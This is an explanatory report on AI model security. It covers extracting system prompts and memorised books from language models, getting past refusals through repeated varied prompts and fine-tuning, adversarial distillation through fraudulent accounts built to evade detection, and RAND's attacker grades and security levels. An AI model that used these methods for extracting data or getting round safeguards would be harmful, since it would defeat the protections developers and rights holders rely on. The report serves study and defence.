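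A simpler method is to get the model to reveal its instructions in conversation. *Just Ask* (2026) used AI coding agents to do this and reported success on all 41 models it tested. Its model-by-model results mainly measure how closely repeated attempts agreed. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with the real instructions, because a model could generate the same plausible but false prompt twice.

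Queries may reveal which model a product uses even when its instructions stay hidden. *From Models to Services* describes a tool called LLMmap, which distinguished 42 model versions with over 95 per cent accuracy in eight exchanges, whatever system prompt was in place. A rival could use this to find out which supplier a company buys from, and an attacker could identify the model and choose a method known to work on it.

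### Memorised training data

Training stores some passages in a model's weights almost word for word, although it is meant to teach general patterns. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, distinguish memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a passage if someone could reconstruct it by examining the model in any way. Extraction is narrower and means getting the model to reproduce the passage in its output, so a failed attempt does not prove that the passage is absent from the weights.

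In the usual test, researchers give the model 50 tokens from a document and check whether it produces the next 50. A correct continuation is very unlikely to be luck. Even if the model gave each correct token a 90 per cent chance, it would produce all 50 only about once in 200 attempts, and ordinary prose is much less predictable.

Nasr and colleagues (2023) carried out the first large extraction of training data from a commercial chatbot, described in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. Post-training had taught ChatGPT to hold a conversation, which mostly kept it from reciting documents. The researchers found an odd request that made it stop conversing and produce long stretches of text, most of it nonsense but some of it copied directly from the training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that the request made ChatGPT output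 training data at 150 times the rate of normal use. The longest exact passage was a little over 4,000 characters, or roughly two pages of a book.

Cooper and colleagues then tested 14 open-weight models on the full text of 200 books, counting a passage as extractable if the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of continuing it exactly. Most models had memorised almost nothing of most books. The largest exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, for which extractable passages covered about 96 per cent of the first Harry Potter book and 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*. Two models of similar size, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had memorised only about 4 and 6 per cent of *The Alchemist*.

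An average across books would obscure how much Llama 3.1 70B had memorised of some of them. The model could reproduce only about 0.6 per cent of passages chosen at random from the collection of pirated books on which Meta trained it, but it had memorised almost all of *1984*. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it generated the rest of the 304 pages nearly perfectly. Cooper and colleagues checked their method on books published after the models' training ended, and extracted only the copyright notice and popular quotations.

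### Books from commercial models

A closed-weight model is harder to test, since the developer controls the settings and adds filters and refusals. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the start of a book and then repeatedly asked for more. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers resubmitted the request with random changes until one version got through. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

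| Model | Share of the book recovered | Attempts to get past the refusal | Cost of generating the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None needed | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None needed | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

Each row of the table describes one run, with settings chosen separately for each model, so the table does not rank the models by safety. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but that does not show whether the later chapters are in its weights. The researchers picked mostly books that Llama was known to have memorised, yet most of their experiments recovered 10 per cent or less.

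Ahmed and colleagues told the four developers about the problem on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended. By then Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat product, though the researchers do not claim their warning was the reason. All four developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

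Refusals and filters were also easy to undo through fine-tuning, a service that lets customers train a provider's model further on their own examples. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text, a task a writing assistant might legitimately do. After training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the models reproduced long passages from books by more than 30 other authors when given only summaries of those books.

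Liu and colleagues recovered 85 to 90 per cent of the words in some books, but they used a looser measure than Ahmed and colleagues. Liu's measure counts any matching run of five or more words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. Coverage averaged 49 per cent in the tests on other authors, and about three-quarters of that came from runs of five to nine words. The long matches are more convincing. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o produced matching runs of more than 50 words that together covered 69 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, whereas before fine-tuning it had produced no matching run longer than 26 words from any of the 81 books.

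Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect, which suggests that fine-tuning on Murakami brought out text already in the weights. A comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 405B supports this. The version without post-training reproduced a lot of the text of the same books, while the post-trained version reproduced almost none until fine-tuning restored most of it. Developers that rely on refusals are therefore hiding training data that remains in the model.

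Novels are convenient for these experiments because researchers can buy a copy and compare it with the model's output, but they are not what a competitor would most want to steal. Data that a developer commissioned privately is probably harder to extract, because models tend to memorise text that appears many times in the training data, and an outsider would not have the opening lines to use as a prompt. When Cooper and colleagues lengthened their prompts from 50 to 800 tokens, the share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* they could extract from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5 per cent to nearly 80 per cent.

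Extraction can still reveal where developers got their data, which they prefer not to discuss. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the passages they had recovered, and 90 per cent of those longer than 150 words were missing from both. But nearly all the books appear in well-known pirate libraries. The researchers call this strong circumstantial evidence that the developers trained on complete books.

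### From price to frequency

An experiment can show that a leak is possible and roughly what it costs. Almost anyone could afford the $4 it took to recover a model's last layer or the $2.44 it took to extract most of a novel. But these prices apply to particular models on particular dates, and a provider can quickly change them by altering a setting.

None of these studies measures how often people do this outside research. Researchers choose targets where they expect to succeed, and they stop once they have proved the point. Carlini and colleagues also had advantages that a thief would lack, since OpenAI had approved the work and later confirmed the answers. Finding the width of a gpt-3.5-turbo model took up to 40 million queries. A provider might notice that many queries from a stranger, although the researchers warn that attackers can often evade systems that detect suspicious queries.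 Only the provider has the logs needed to check whether anyone has tried.

The low price of stealing parameters through queries may not tempt many thieves, because someone who wants a model's abilities can copy them by distillation without knowing its weights. Carlini and colleagues left open whether parameter theft adds to the threat from distillation.

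## Observation of live services: large-scale copying through distillation

Since early 2026, developers have published what they found when they searched their own logs for distillation. These reports describe copying by real competitors, which the experiments on query extraction could not observe. But outsiders cannot see the logs, and the developers have a commercial interest in what the public thinks of their rivals.

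### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student has usually been through pre-training and can already write fluently. Its developer picks a skill to improve, such as finding bugs in software, and prepares thousands of prompts that exercise it. The developer sends the prompts to the teacher and discards poor answers, such as code that fails its tests. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to produce the remaining answers. Afterwards, the developer can test the student and collect more of the teacher's answers on whatever it still gets wrong.

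The student's error on each token is −ln q, where q is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. If training raises q from 0.2 to 0.5, the error falls from 1.61 to 0.69. Suppose that at some point in a sentence the teacher picks token A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent. Over many answers, the student's average error there is −0.6 ln q(A) − 0.3 ln q(B) − 0.1 ln q(C). A student that gives each token a probability of one third averages 1.10. The lowest possible average is 0.90, which the student reaches only by matching the teacher's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

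The student therefore moves towards the teacher's probabilities even if the service returns only text. Hiding log-probabilities made parameter extraction more expensive, but distillation still works if the distiller collects more answers.

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Helen Toner heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. She said developers now commonly use distillation to produce training data, because good data is scarce and a strong model can write a lot of it.

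Developers can use a stronger model for more than producing example answers to train a student model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes developers using one to remove errors from training data they already have. They can also have it grade the student's attempts at hard problems, such as converting a whole program into another programming language, where a weak grader would miss mistakes. The student then learns from the grades through reinforcement learning.

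Distillers particularly want the teacher's chain of thought, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. It shows the student how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. Many US developers hide this working from customers, but CNAS says carefully worded prompts can still extract it.

### What the student gets

Distillation cannot copy a whole model, as Toner told the senators. The student model keeps its own weights and learns only what the chosen prompts bring out. Its developer still has to pay for pre-training, unlike someone who steals the weights.

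The teacher's safeguards mostly do not carry over to the student. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit body of large AI developers, told Congress that distillation transfers capabilities but not the protections that go with them (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). If a developer publishes the student's weights, criminals can use those capabilities without the original developer's filters or account checks.

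Distillation, like theft of weights, does not copy the teacher's filters. The student could learn the teacher's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but only if the training examples included refusals, and a developer who wants useful answers will probably discard those. Still, the loss of safeguards is more an expectation than a finding. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says distilled models are "unlikely" to keep them but gives no test results. The student's developer can also train it to follow other rules. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had Anthropic's model Claude write politically safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid censored topics.

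### Ordinary and adversarial use

Distillation is a standard technique. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and OpenAI sells tools that let business customers train custom versions of its models. Academics often distil commercial models for research. Developers generally tolerate this if the researchers do not build a competing product.

Adversarial distillation uses the same training methods as ordinary distillation, but at scale and against the teacher model's terms of use, usually through disguised accounts. CNAS uses a narrower definition that covers only copying for a foreign adversary or for companies under its control, so an American start-up that copied OpenAI's models in this way would not count.

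People in the industry disagree about when distillation is acceptable, as Fortune (2026) reported after Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February. Critics point out that Anthropic and OpenAI trained their own models on other people's writing, mostly without permission or payment. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, noted that several lawsuits make this argument. The developers' own conduct makes it harder for them to argue that training on someone else's output is wrong in itself, but it does not excuse opening thousands of accounts under false identities.

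### What the developers found

Anthropic published the most detailed description of this copying. In February 2026, it said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, although it does not sell access to the model in China.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted | How Anthropic identified it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
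| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewrites | Request metadata traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, use of tools by agents | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools by agents | Metadata, infrastructure and timing that fitted its product plans |

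MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for under 1 per cent. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens in one stage of post-training its R1 model. CNAS concludes that even a third of the extracted tokens would exceed R1's data by orders of magnitude, but a third would be roughly 8 to 21 times as much. The companies also did not take equal shares. If all the exchanges were of similar length, DeepSeek's part would come to only 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than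 the R1 dataset. The comparison is more meaningful for MiniMax, which took a much larger share.

OpenAI and Google had made their own disclosures on 12 February, eleven days before Anthropic. In a memo to the House committee on competition with China, OpenAI described a "maturing ecosystem" of Chinese distillers who changed their methods as its defences improved. Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to extract its model's reasoning, but did not name the culprit.

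The reported numbers then grew. Anthropic accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million interactions in six weeks. In September, the company reported more campaigns, including some by Moonshot and Z.AI, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu. Anthropic's September figure was nearly 200 million exchanges, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rise may reflect more copying, better detection or both.

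### The White House and Kimi K3

The US government took up the accusations in April 2026, when a White House memo blamed foreign entities, mainly in China, for deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil US models. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reported that the State Department then sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

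Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July. The company said K3 came close to the best American models but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, claimed on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He said the company had built an internal platform for switching between routes into US models to avoid detection.

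Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this, and Moonshot did not respond to Johnson's request for comment before his article appeared. But the company has told Chinese media that K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some AI researchers objected to the lack of evidence and pointed to K3's technical innovations.

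The timing limits how much Fable can have contributed to K3. Anthropic published Fable 5's safety documentation on 9 June, 37 days before K3 came out. A pseudonymous commentator quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* claimed that Moonshot was evaluating K3 internally by April or May. If so, Fable can hardly have influenced K3's pre-training, but Moonshot could still have used its answers in the last weeks of post-training. MiniMax's switch within 24 hours shows how quickly a prepared company can start collecting from a new model. Kratsios's claim that Moonshot used Fable is therefore compatible with Moonshot's claim that K3's main advances came from elsewhere.

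US officials complained about distillation at meetings in Chengdu in July, and Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm promises, according to a US official quoted in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. On 27 July Beijing in turn accused Americans of distilling Chinese models, The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates as Beijing accuses Washington* (2026) reported.

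### The September warning

In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They repeated the claim about Fable and K3, and said that MiniMax had tried to trick Anthropic's coding agent into believing it was a MiniMax product.

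The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million because it left out the cost of data obtained by distillation. The criticism is fair if the figure is taken as a total, though the agencies did not estimate how much distillation would add.

Their strongest claim was that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the number of tokens a company collects does not show how much those tokens improved its model. Billions of tokens may be a lot for post-training, but developers pre-train leading models on trillions of words.

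Some details in the warning are also hard to reconcile. The agencies listed GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in early 2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they did not mention any. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download. These problems do not disprove the campaigns, but they are a reason to doubt that the list is a precise record of which models were used to train which.

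### What outsiders can check

Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence: account records, payment details and network addresses. Anthropic says other companies saw the same actors on their platforms in some cases, which is better than relying on one company's logs. The agencies' warning may not be fully independent confirmation, because the government may have got some of its information from the developers.

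Anyone with access to K3 can test how it describes itself. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. The result suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude, but it does not show how the text got there. Moonshot could have collected it through disguised accounts, scraped conversations that other people posted online, or used data from another model that had learned from Claude. K3's published weights do not show which of these happened, because a weights file does not list the training data or its sources.

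The Straits Times carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents. The documents described researchers collecting answers and code from US models, and companies writing software to automate the work. Chinese firms and universities had used OpenAI's models and other US tools to build training data for systems including Alibaba's Qwen. This is the firmest public evidence that the practice is widespread, because other researchers can read the same kinds of document. But much of it concerns small models for industrial use, and it does not confirm what Anthropic said about particular accounts.

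Outsiders can also study the market for resold access. CNAS scanned the internet for two Chinese-developed programs that resellers use and found unusual concentrations of them in Hong Kong and Singapore. It also found that the leading reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had made more than 50,000 sales. These sales show that the route exists, but not how much of the traffic is distillation, because the buyers include ordinary programmers who cannot get Claude in China.

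### How developers detect a campaign

A single account used for distillation may look legitimate. Anthropic's figures for Alibaba average 1,152 interactions per account over six weeks, or about 27 a day, which a busy programmer could easily send. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts. It gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Many customers might send something similar, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is building a training set.

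Developers can combine evidence about what a customer asks, who pays for the account, where the traffic comes from and how the customer behaves over time. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) listed some of the agencies' warning signs, including accounts that run without a break, new subscriptions that reach their usage limits almost immediately, and sudden changes in identifying details.

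Distillers try to remove or disguise each of these signs. Many buy access through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that send requests through their own accounts and servers. According to Anthropic, one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the network opened another. CNAS found that one reseller lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary business expenses.

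Resellers cannot hide prompts, because the model must process them to answer. But a distiller can reach the same OpenAI model through OpenAI's own service, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's, and split its prompts among them so that none of the three companies sees enough to recognise the pattern.

Privacy promises make it difficult to combine evidence of copying that is split between companies. Amazon tells customers of its AI service that it does not share their prompts or the models' answers with the developers of those models. Anthropic may therefore see little or nothing of what someone does with Claude through Amazon. Amazon has the records but has less reason to search them, because it sells many developers' models and does not depend on any one of them staying ahead.

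Routing services such as OpenRouter also limit what AI developers can see about who uses their models. These services let customers reach many companies' models through one connection, and may pass on requests under their own credentials. The routing service can identify the customer, but the AI developer may see only the routing service. If someone runs free routing software on their own machines, no outside company holds the missing records. AI developers have begun to exchange technical indicators, partly through the FMF, to help fill these gaps.

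### What developers do about suspected distillers

A developer can close a distiller's accounts, but doing so alerts the distiller that it has been noticed. The agencies also recommended changing the answers. A developer can shorten the reasoning, vary the style or switch a suspected distiller to a weaker model without telling the distiller. The model trained on those answers then learns less from each one, and the distiller may waste computing power on poor examples.

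This could hurt honest customers. Toner warned that many measures against distillation would also flag legitimate use. A hospital or software company whose account was wrongly suspended would know and could complain, but one that secretly received worse answers might rely on them. Distillers may also notice the worse answers, since the agencies say distillers check the quality of what they collect for signs of such countermeasures.

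### Has distillation cut the US lead?

The agencies believe distillation has helped Chinese companies catch up while spending less on research and computing power, as ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reported. Meserole has said a US lead of 12 to 18 months has shrunk to between four and six months.

Published measurements differ on whether the gap between open-weight and closed-weight models has narrowed. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed-weight ones from 2023 to October 2025, and about four months behind since January 2026, so the lag had not shrunk. The UK government's AI Security Institute did find a narrowing, according to NDTV. It judged leading Chinese open-weight models to be level with closed-weight models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten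 months for most of 2025.

These figures measure different things. Some open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, are American, so the lag Epoch AI reports does not directly measure the gap between the two countries. The size of the gap also depends on the choice of tests. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on software engineering than on abstract puzzles. This could be because coding skill is easier to extract through distillation, or because Chinese companies chose to concentrate on skills that customers pay for.

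Even if everyone agreed on the size of the gap, they could not tell from it how much distillation had contributed. To measure that directly, researchers would have to train a Chinese company's model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS points out that analysts have neither the starting model nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

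CNAS nevertheless thinks the contribution is large. It argues that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market are unlikely to put so much effort into something that does not work. It cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who urged Chinese AI companies to stop relying on shortcuts. It also notes that China has few firms that sell expert-written training data, so Chinese AI developers may be getting the equivalent from US models.

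The first of these arguments shows that the companies expected a benefit, but not how large the benefit was. Collecting answers is cheap compared with training a leading model, so it could be worth doing for a modest gain. Some of the traffic may not have been distillation, since the agencies themselves say that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding agent for its own software development.

Toner drew a more cautious conclusion from much of the same evidence. She told the senators there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil US models, and that they clearly gain from it. But she thought distillation was unlikely to be the only, or even the main, reason they can stay so close behind US companies. She said their researchers also make real innovations, and that the companies may obtain secrets through hacking and insiders. She worried that a narrow campaign against distillation could draw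 effort away from those other threats.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that he expects defences against distillation to slow mainly post-training, and therefore the updates that companies release between major models. Limits on computing power would do more to slow the pre-training of the next major model.

Better evidence could come from Chinese companies' progress once developers block more of this traffic. In April, Kratsios predicted that the abilities of distilled models might not last as defences improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but fell behind schedule, and The Business Times reported that safeguards against distillation were partly to blame. This supports the view that Z.AI depended on US models to some extent. But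 new US restrictions on its access to overseas computing power took effect in the same month, so later delays will be hard to attribute to either cause.

Distillation probably makes post-training faster and cheaper for Chinese companies, especially for coding and reasoning. Public evidence is insufficient to say how many months it has cut from the US lead.

### An unsettled legal position

No US law clearly forbids distillation. Aishwarya Tiwari, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, examined four areas of law that a developer might use and found a gap in each.

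Copyright gives developers little help against distillation, because US law requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. An answer that Claude writes by itself therefore has no copyright for a distiller to infringe. Also in 2025, a court ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use. That ruling favoured Anthropic, but a distiller could make a similar argument about training on Claude's answers.

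Trade-secret law fits distillation poorly, because a developer sells its model's answers to the public. *Compulife Software v. Newman* offers a possible way round this. The defendants had hired a hacker to copy 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the appeals court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret and that using a bot to take so much of it could be improper. A developer might argue that its model is likewise secret as a whole, though customers can see individual answers. The comparison is imperfect, because an API customer has express permission to send queries by computer and pays for each one.

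Contract law is the most direct remedy, because the big developers' terms of use forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. But a contract binds only the parties to it, and a company that buys collected answers from a reseller may never have accepted the developer's terms. A developer may also struggle to enforce a US judgment against a company in China.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prohibits access without authorisation. Tiwari argues that a paying customer with a valid account has authorisation, even if the customer uses the answers for a forbidden purpose. CNAS thinks that a distiller who uses fraudulent credentials, however, may violate the Act and may also commit wire fraud. The campaigns that Anthropic described used deception to get access, so they are more exposed to prosecution than distillation through honest accounts.

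In December 2024 Microsoft brought a civil case over this kind of access, suing the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for its OpenAI models. Customers used the models to make fake sexual images. The named defendants lived in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the UK. CNAS notes that similar businesses can close and reopen under another name.

The bills before Congress deal only with foreign distillers. If an American company used accounts in its own name to buy answers from a rival's model, then trained a competing model on them, the rival would have a claim for breach of contract and probably not much else.

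## Expert threat analysis: what it would take to keep weights and methods secret

A developer has to decide in advance which attackers to plan for and how to stop them. The most capable attackers rarely appear in public cases, so *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) relied heavily on the judgement of specialists. Later work has adopted its grades of attacker and levels of protection.

### Five grades of attacker

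The researchers interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, twelve were security specialists from government and industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI companies, and two were experts on insiders. With their help, the researchers divided attacks into five grades of operational capacity (OC):

| Grade | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
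| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or one insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, for a year, with a state's resources | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
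| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, for years, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

The grades describe single operations, so the same state can appear in more than one row. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. An insider has far less money than a criminal gang, but RAND put both in OC3 because a developer has to invest about the same amount to stop either.

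The researchers then sorted 38 techniques for stealing weights, which they call attack vectors, into nine groups:

| Group | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting a software flaw that the vendor does not know about |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access controls | Using a backdoor in a login product |
| Bypassing the access controls | Finding a second, less secure copy of the weights |
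| Attacks specific to AI | Distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Picking up the signals that a computer gives off |
| Physical access | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | Tampering with outside code that the developer uses |
| Human intelligence | Bribing or extorting an employee |

The researchers listed a technique if they found evidence that somebody had used it successfully. They also included some techniques that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge, and a few that several experts said attackers had used in secret.

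The experts scored how feasible each technique was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They had to imagine a single operation against an average technology company with only basic protection. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker needed other techniques to obtain them. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the researchers used judgement to combine the answers. They ignored any claim that a grade of attacker could not use a technique if attackers of that grade had already used it.

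A low score is less comforting if attackers try often. If each attempt independently had a 10 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

RAND used the scores to define five security levels (SL), each meant to stop the attacker with the same number. It placed the defence against each technique in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for that technique. Eight techniques scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so only a developer worried about states needs the defences against them. The researchers revised the lists with the experts several times, partly to add backup protection in case one defence failed.

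### What the levels require

SL1 is ordinary good practice. Employees log in with a password and a second proof of identity, administrators keep software fairly up to date, and the company logs who opens sensitive files. RAND advises companies at this level to buy standard security products rather than build their own, because building their own is more likely to introduce flaws than fix them. SL2 applies the same basics more thoroughly, bans weights from laptops, and requires outside security reviews. It does not cover insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

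SL3 is the first level that should stop an employee from stealing the weights. The developer keeps them on dedicated machines under central control. Staff work with the model through software that makes the weights hard to copy, and the most sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. Guards regularly search the premises for intruders and hidden devices. The developer also hires an elite outside team to attack its systems, and gives them its designs and source code so that the test covers what an insider could do.

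At SL4, a developer no longer relies on software alone for its most important protections. For example, it uses hardware to limit how much data can leave, so that an intruder who takes over the computer still cannot raise the limit.

At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, except where customers use the model. Nobody enters the room unsupervised. The developer makes its own hardware and software or buys from extremely reliable suppliers, and engineers verify key hardware mathematically. The model takes the same time to produce every answer, because differences in timing can reveal information. Engineers may not plug in an outside device to find the fault when a critical system breaks down.

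The number of independent layers of security rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer independently failed in one attack out of ten, two layers would both fail in one out of 100, and eight would all fail in one out of 100 million. Real layers are less independent, since one administrator's password or a flaw in one type of chip may defeat several at once.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Developers would still have to create some of the necessary products, and would probably need help from national security agencies. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously than the four lower levels. A system at those levels "can likely" stop the matching attacker, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

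### What each control prevents

The simplest control is to keep fewer copies of the weights and let fewer people read them. This removes forgotten copies on poorly protected machines and leaves fewer employees for a spy to bribe. Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights could not be secure unless a developer cut the number of people with access to perhaps the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The two groups disagreed partly about what counts as access, since researchers can use a model without being able to open the file containing its weights.

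Encryption protects a file on a disk or on its way between machines, but a chip normally has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. An intruder who controls the server can then copy them from memory. Confidential computing closes this gap by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the chip. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft set of requirements for the top level, describe how this should work on AI chips:

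1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which the chip uses to prove its identity and show what software it is running.
2. The owner of the weights checks this proof, then sends the encrypted weights.
3. The chip blocks the server's access to the relevant memory, decrypts the weights and does the calculation.
4. The chip encrypts the results before it lets the server read that memory again.

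A hacker who takes over the server, or a dishonest technician at a cloud provider, would then get only encrypted data. The experts in the 2024 study overwhelmingly favoured this control, although it was not yet ready for everyday use. In *AI Security Priorities*, a panel of more than 20 specialists ranked it fourth in importance among possible improvements to AI security, and ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

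Chips on sale in early 2026 did not meet the full specification. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for some of their protection, and that commercial designs are not meant to resist physical attacks. A thief might also run several individually harmless, approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. The chip could prevent this by accepting only an approved sequence, but it is unclear whether that would be practical for training and research.

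Disconnecting a network from the internet defends against remote intrusion, because an outsider cannot reach it with a stolen password. But people still have to bring in data and updates, and attackers have learned to get inside through those transfers. RAND cites Iran's nuclear programme as one example of a serious breach at an organisation that had invested heavily in security.

An isolated computer also gives off electromagnetic signals that someone nearby may be able to read. The draft standard calls for shielded cabinets that weaken these signals by 100 decibels, which reduces their power to one ten-billionth. It also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the rooms.

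Vetting is meant to stop a state from planting or recruiting an employee. Thiergart and colleagues sort every job into five tiers by access. Everyone fills in a private version of the long background form the US government uses for security clearances, and investigators interview candidates for the top two tiers, along with their references. The company repeats its checks every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. Only top-tier staff may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. A company still cannot search intelligence files for a candidate's name, so a well-prepared agent might pass.

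Supply-chain checks are meant to catch tampering before a product reaches the developer. Inspectors can X-ray components, test a sample of chips and trace the origin of parts. A developer can also put two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series on each link between its buildings, so that a hidden flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues consider training data part of the supply chain too. They want developers to screen all outside data, but concede that no existing method reliably detects a sophisticated attack.

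Most of these controls do little against distillation. SL3 limits how many questions one account can ask, but distillers already use thousands of accounts.

### The arithmetic of a data limit

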